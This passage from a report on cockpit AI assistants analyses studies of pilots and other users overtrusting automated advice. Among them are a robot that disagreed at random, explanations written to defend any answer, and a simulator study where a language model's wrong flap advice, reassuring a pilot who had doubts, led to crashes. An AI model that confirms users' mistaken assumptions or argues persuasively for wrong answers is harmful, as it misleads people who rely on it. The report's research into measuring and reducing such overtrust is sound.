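The FAA's other reason is that software fails differently from people. A tired first officer slows down, makes small mistakes and may admit to being tired. Software can work perfectly until it is given a case outside its training data, then produce an absurd answer with no sign of uncertainty. A pilot who thinks of the assistant as a person may watch for the wrong signs. The FAA wants pilots to understand that such a system is "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate".

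Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues that shows how such misunderstandings can arise. Participants guided a robot through a crowded area. They and the robot could question each other, but nobody questioned the robot. When the researchers asked why, some answers revealed mistaken ideas about how the robot worked. Wright and colleagues think participants may have been applying habits from human conversation that were poorly suited to communicating with the robot.

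The roadmap cites no experiments in support of the principle and does not test whether a name or a friendly voice changes what pilots expect. The principle mostly concerns how people describe AI and assign responsibility for it, and it does not prohibit spoken messages. The FAA even avoids writing about trust in AI and refers instead to the designer's duty to assure safety. That is a sensible way to certify a system, but pilots will still trust the system to some degree, and someone has to measure how much.

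### What a pilot needs from the manner

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says DARWIN's design should keep human pilots as the ultimate decision-makers, and the FAA accepts that AI may control some flight functions. They disagree about whether a human-like manner helps pilots. The table lists what each human-like cue could offer and how a designer might provide the same benefit without making the system seem like a person.

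| Cue | What the pilot may need | A plainer way to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | A warning while looking outside | A tone and a short recorded phrase |
| First-person speech | To know who is doing a task | A label such as "Assistant: descent" |
| Name | To know which system sent a message | The system's function, such as "Diversion planner" |
| Politeness | No interruption during urgent work | Holding back less urgent messages |
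| Turn-taking | A chance to ask questions and confirm actions | Standard spoken requests and confirmations |
| Body | Someone or something to work the controls | Motors on the levers, or robot arms without a face |

The plainer versions cover most of a pilot's needs. On the *Royal Majesty*, a prominent message that the GPS signal had been lost would have given the crew the fact they were missing, even if it did not sound like a person.

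Turn-taking is the hardest cue to replace, because a pilot who does not know which menu to open can still ask, "What happens if A closes?" This matters more when the pilot is alone and busy. But asking in ordinary words may also lead the pilot to expect the system to have a colleague's common sense. Standard phrases are quicker than a long conversation and limit what the pilot expects, but they leave out questions nobody planned for.

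First-person speech may have one advantage too. If pilots react like the users of Kim and colleagues' search tool, "I'm not sure, but" might make them check a recommendation when an impersonal phrase would not. This would be useful only if the assistant expressed doubt when it was more likely to be wrong. A number or a coloured symbol might also work just as well with trained pilots.

For now, there is better evidence for copying a good colleague's timing than for copying a colleague's personality. The FAA's claim about failures is untested, but it would be fairly easy to test with pilots. Two groups could use versions of an assistant that give the same facts at the same times, one with a name and conversational speech and the other with plain labels. Researchers would then ask both groups to predict what the assistant would do if it lost its weather data or received a wrong runway length.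 If the group with the conversational version made worse predictions, that would be strong evidence for the FAA's advice. If both groups did equally well, developers could choose the version that pilots find easier to work with, provided it did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

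## When trust exceeds reliability

The concern that a persuasive assistant could mislead a crew rests on four claims:

1. Explanations and human-like cues make a system seem more intelligent.
2. People trust a system more when it seems intelligent.
3. Neither the impression of intelligence nor the trust depends on how often the system is right.
4. People who trust a system more check its advice less.

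If all four are true, pilots will check a fluent assistant that gives explanations less often than an equally accurate plain one. They won't necessarily miss more of its errors, because an explanation can also make each check more effective. Suppose pilots check 60 percent of a plain assistant's recommendations and notice 70 percent of the errors in those they check, so they catch 42 percent of its errors. If explanations cut checking to 45 percent but let pilots notice 95 percent of the errors in the recommendations they checked, they would catch about 43 percent.

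Explanations can help people check automated advice. Students in the first IMPACT experiment rejected more wrong advice when the agent disclosed more. Explanations are therefore a concern only if they discourage checking more than they improve it, which probably depends on what they contain.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a machine when they are unsure. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and participants could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

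To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. In fact, it did not analyse the photographs, and it disagreed with participants in half of the trials whether or not they were right.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
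| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Answers right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions about killing that went against the person's first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

When the robot agreed, people changed their answers only 1 or 2 percent of the time. The students would have done much better to ignore the robot. They were right 72 percent of the time, so a robot that disagreed with them without regard to accuracy was right in only about 28 percent of those disagreements.

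Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent on the Godspeed questionnaire after the task had more often given way to it by changing their answers. In the statistical model, a rating one standard deviation higher (about 0.7 points out of 5) was associated with 1.7 times the odds of changing an answer among the students and 1.9 times among the online participants. For someone who would otherwise change their answer 58 percent of the time, 1.7 times the odds means changing it about 70 percent of the time.

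Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not only to conform. That is plausible, but people rated the robot after making their decisions, and anyone who had just given way to it several times had a reason to call it intelligent.

The experiments give little support to the claim that human-like cues make a machine seem more intelligent. Some of the students sat with a life-size humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a screen. Those who sat with the robot rated it slightly more intelligent (4.09 compared with 3.86) but did not defer to it more. This is only weak evidence against a link between perceived intelligence and trust, because such a small difference in ratings would be expected to raise the share of changed answers only from 58 to about 63 percent, an increase the experiment could easily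 have missed.

Each online participant had one of three robots: the animated humanoid, with its gestures and facial expressions; a plain device with cameras that spoke the same lines; or the same device showing its verdicts in a text box, without reacting to what people chose. The robots' average intelligence ratings were 4.00, 4.17 and 3.97 respectively, with no significant differences. People changed their answers in 68, 69 and 65 percent of disagreements, so they deferred to the text-box version almost as often as to the two conversational robots.

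The evidence for explanations is slightly better, because students in the second IMPACT experiment rated the agent's aptitude higher when it disclosed more.

By this report's definition, the participants overtrusted the robot, but they were not foolish to do so. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, and the robot had agreed with them in the practice trial. Someone who believes that a robot is right 80 percent of the time should usually follow it when unsure. A crew with a new assistant also lacks a record of its errors, but the crew can check its output against the weather message. The participants had no such source, so the experiments are evidence that people defer to a robot when unsure, not that they fail to check it.

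The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence by about 16 points, even though it was no evidence that they were right. The increase was larger among those who thought the robot intelligent. A crew who already prefer Airport B could get the same false reassurance from an assistant that recommends it based on an old forecast.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Participants rated the robots' intelligence at about 4 out of 5 even though the robots were guessing, so a system can seem intelligent without being reliable. Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In Parasuraman and Miller's etiquette experiment, people trusted an equally reliable aid more when it did not nag them. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study trusted the more reliable aid more, but the researchers had told them how reliable it was. Without such information, people have little to judge an aid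 by except its explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately created that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

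| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 72% |

According to the abstract, the reasoning text and the one-sided argument both made people accept more answers, whether or not the answers were right. The figures do not support this for the reasoning text, because people who read it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and it did so slightly, from 54 to 58 percent.

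The paper's measure of "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47 percent, for people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to those people's limited knowledge, but that applies equally to the other groups.

The study is also too small to distinguish between most of these conditions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone would often produce a gap of seven percentage points between two groups. That is as large as the apparent benefit of showing arguments on both sides, and the main text includes no significance tests.

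The helpfulness ratings are more worrying than the acceptance rates. People were asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and they rated the one-sided argument highest. But that argument could not have described how R1 reached the answer, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it afterwards to defend whatever answer it was given. EASA's requirement for valid explanations is meant to address this problem, and it seems users cannot be relied on to notice it.

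People who found the full reasoning text helpful accepted 87 percent of the answers as right, though only half of all the answers in the study were right. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36 percent and made more correct judgements overall. How helpful people find an explanation may therefore be a poor sign of whether it helps them judge answers correctly.

Unlike these participants, pilots know the subject. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw no explanation judged 80 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who saw both sides. The second figure may be based on as few as 13 answers, so the difference is only weak evidence that explanations can distract people who don't need them.

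### Trust, checking and complacency

In automation research, complacency means monitoring or questioning a system too little because it seems to be working. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, looked for it in two experiments that predate Wright's study of conversation styles. In each, 60 participants from a university pool guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching camera pictures for threats. An agent proposed 18 route changes, six of them wrong, and messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the errors.

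One group saw only the agent's proposals. A second group also saw the reason for each proposal, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the proposals, the reasons and how many hours ago the agent had received the report. In one experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the other, it showed hazards on both routes, and the agent gave longer reasons that included how much weight it put on each hazard. The table converts the average numbers of mistakes into percentages.

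| Hazards shown on the map | What the agent disclosed | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | No reason | 46% | 93% | 58.6 |
| Current route only | Reason | 81% | 91% | 54.4 |
| Current route only | Reason and age of report | 56% | 94% | 61.6 |
| Both routes | No reason | 83% | 69% | 51.0 |
| Both routes | Reasons | 85% | 68% | 51.8 |
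| Both routes | Reasons and age of report | 75% | 74% | 52.0 |

When people knew only about their current route, a one-line reason led them to reject far more of the wrong advice and hardly any more of the right advice. They also trusted the agent least, although only the difference from the group that saw the report's age was significant. This is the opposite of what the argument for concern predicts. The explanation seems to have made people more critical of an agent that was wrong a third of the time.

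Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity, which led people to fall back on the agent's suggestion. Someone who reads that a report of a bomb is four hours old still has to guess whether the bomb is there. This result counts against printing the age of the storm forecast beside a diversion recommendation, as DLR's pilots asked and earlier sections of this report suggested. The age may be more useful in a cockpit, because pilots have a much better idea of how quickly a storm forecast goes out of date, but it would be safer to test this. The message "newer forecast available" would leave less to interpret.

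The group that saw the age also scored higher than the group that saw only the reason on questions about what was around the convoy. It had better situation awareness (SA) of the surroundings but made worse decisions about the route. Wright and colleagues suspect that these people attended less to the route because they were watching their surroundings.

It is less clear that they were complacent. The researchers counted each acceptance of wrong advice as complacent behaviour, but people can accept wrong advice after thinking hard about it. The researchers expected complacent people to decide quickly, but people who saw the age took an average of 7.9 seconds to accept wrong advice, compared with 6.1 seconds for those who saw only the reason. These times are at least as consistent with confusion as with complacency.

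In the experiment that showed both routes on the map, the agent's reasons did not significantly affect how much wrong advice people accepted. Even without reasons, people rejected 83 percent of it. But they also rejected 31 percent of the right advice, compared with 7 percent when they had less information about the task. Having more information seems to have made people more willing to overrule the agent in general, without making them much better at judging when they should.

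None of this measures checking directly. The best evidence on checking in this report comes from the NASA study, in which pilots opened the weather and charts less often once the planner displayed its probability of success. Even in that study, trust and checking did not change together, since adding reasons raised trust without reducing checking further.

The claims in the argument have mixed support, and a chain of weak effects produces a very weak one. If an explanation raises perceived intelligence by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived intelligence raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust lowers checking by 0.4, then the explanation lowers checking by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 standard deviations. That is too small to notice in any of these experiments.

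That offers little reassurance, because a display can also make checking seem unnecessary without making the system seem more intelligent. The NASA pilots did not need to admire the planner to feel that a 90 percent chance of success made further checking unnecessary. An experiment that measured only perceived intelligence and trust would miss this effect.

### Simulated take-offs at Telluride

The most alarming result with actual pilots comes from *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, which tested two assistants in a desktop flight simulator. The 23 volunteers included a higher proportion of private pilots and a lower proportion of airline pilots than the US pilot population. Flying alone, they had to take a fully loaded Beechcraft G36, a small single-engine aeroplane, out of Telluride in the Colorado mountains at 39°C. Heat and altitude thin the air, which reduces engine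 power and lift.

Pilots in one group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, by voice or text. Claude could search the aircraft's manual, instructional videos and information about the airport. Pilots in the other group had LISA, a system the researchers built. LISA read the same flight data the pilot could see, compared the flight with reports of past accidents and near misses, and gave short, unprompted alerts. The pilots knew they were testing one of two assistants but not which one the researchers had made.

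In the first scenario, a faulty engine reached 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the only safe choice was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80 percent of the pilots with LISA avoided the accident.

The researchers then explained the fault and started a second scenario, in which the engine worked. The wind favoured taking off to the east, towards a canyon with no way out, but taking off to the west was safer. The flaps had to be up, which few pilots would guess, because most training aircraft take off better with flaps slightly lowered. The correct setting was in a 419-page manual. Pilots had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet.

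Everyone with LISA succeeded, compared with four of the 11 with the language model. Nine of those 11 did not use the model in this scenario. The two who did received wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. According to Arnold and colleagues, the model confirmed the mistaken assumption that most pilots already had and reassured a pilot who had doubts. They describe the two crashes as the first simulated fatal accidents linked to a language model's hallucinations.

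That is a clear example of overtrust causing harm, but the comparison between the groups is little evidence of how often it happens. Seven pilots with the language model failed the second scenario, including five of the nine who had not asked it anything. At that rate, two pilots picked at random would both have crashed about three times in ten. The evidence against the model is therefore the wrong and relevant information it gave the pilots, not the crash rate.

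Arnold and colleagues take the behaviour of the nine pilots who gave up on the model as a sign of frustration and lost trust after the first scenario. Many pilots complained that the model said too much, though some of the nine may have been too busy to ask. Either way, a fluent and knowledgeable assistant did not keep most pilots' trust after one bad flight. Pilots who stopped asking would have missed the right flap setting even if the model had known it.

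LISA's results are impressive but hard to generalise. The researchers modelled the scenarios on real accidents, and LISA used accident reports. LISA also had access to the flight data, whereas the language model depended on the pilot's questions and so was unlikely to help with a fault the pilot had not noticed. There was no group without an assistant, so we don't know how many pilots would have crashed unaided. The paper reports no wrong alerts from LISA, so although its pilots did well to follow it, they might have followed a false alert just as readily.

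Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and much more capable models have replaced it. A current model might well find the right page of the manual, so the result does not show how often today's assistants would be wrong about flaps. The Stanford and Air Force flights should provide more evidence on this, but the team was still analysing them in January 2026.

### What might reduce overtrust

Showing uncertainty is the most obvious remedy. It works best when it helps a crew decide which recommendations to check. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, marking 80 as 95 percent certain and 20 as 60 percent certain, and these figures are accurate. It will make four errors in the first group and eight in the second. Pilots with time for only 20 checks can find eight of the 12 errors by checking the uncertain recommendations, but only two or three by checking at random.

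The remaining four errors look the same as the 76 right recommendations. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, perhaps because people could not tell right from wrong advice that carried the same score. Palod and colleagues also cite research in which the confidence that language models reported was often too high.

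Confidence scores should help pilots more than they helped those participants, because pilots can look something up. The first IMPACT experiment, where decisions were best when the display included uncertainty, is consistent with this. But the score has to lead to a check, because if it replaces one, as the NASA planner's probability seems to have done, a wrong score may be worse than no score.

Giving the source of an answer is a more modest remedy, and probably a better one for questions about manuals. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained inconsistencies. At Telluride, a link to the page on flap settings would have let a pilot check the answer before starting the engine, but it would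 have been much less useful during the takeoff roll.

An assistant could also give reasons against its own advice. For the diversion, it might display "For B: clear weather. Against B: runway condition not checked, 15 minutes above the reserve." In Palod and colleagues' study, the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also accepted fewer right answers than the group that saw only supporting arguments, a drawback that matters more as a system improves.

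Taken at face value, those acceptance rates mean that showing both sides, rather than a one-sided argument, reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right answers by six. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, showing both sides produces more correct decisions only when the system is wrong more than about 36 percent of the time. For a system that is wrong once in 100 times, following wrong advice would have to be about 56 times as bad as rejecting right advice for showing both sides to be better. That might be true in an aircraft if following the wrong advice leads to a crash and rejecting the right advice delays the flight by five minutes, but it might not be if the crew have little fuel.

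These figures are rough, and acceptance rates would change with a much better system. Still, they suggest that an assistant should mention real objections but not produce one for every recommendation. Crews would soon learn to skip objections that appeared every time.

Other designs make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate first, or giving advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. In the diversion, the assistant could ask the crew which airport they favour before it shows its own choice. This would take a few seconds and let them compare the two choices.

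Advice on request is riskier because pilots may stop asking for it, as most did with the language model at Telluride. Making people more sceptical also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced excessive reliance on language models without helping people rely on them more appropriately.

A related approach is to inform pilots before there is anything to recommend. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots deciding on diversions. It compared recommendations with "continuous support", which helps pilots gather information and form their own view throughout the decision. Pilots thought more about matters outside the system's limits with this support, and they decided faster when the system combined it with recommendations.

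There is good reason to expect this to help with overtrust. In Holbrook and colleagues' student experiment, people who stood by their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave way. A crew who had watched the fuel margin for Airport B shrink during the cruise would have their own view when the runway closed, and could compare the recommendation with it in seconds. The support could still spread an error if the running display and the recommendation used the same old forecast.

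The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has proposed a stricter remedy in opposing "black box" systems. This would keep language models from advising pilots in flight, so pilots would not have to judge that advice. It would also rule out assistants that make fewer mistakes than the crew would.

Pilots need some experience of the assistant being wrong, whatever its display looks like, and normal flying is unlikely to provide it. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice once in 200 diversions and a pilot has two diversions a year for 30 years. About three pilots in four would retire without ever receiving bad advice. A simulator session could include several bad recommendations in an afternoon, each with a clue in the weather or the manual that the crew could find. It would also need plenty of good recommendations, or crews would learn to reject every recommendation.
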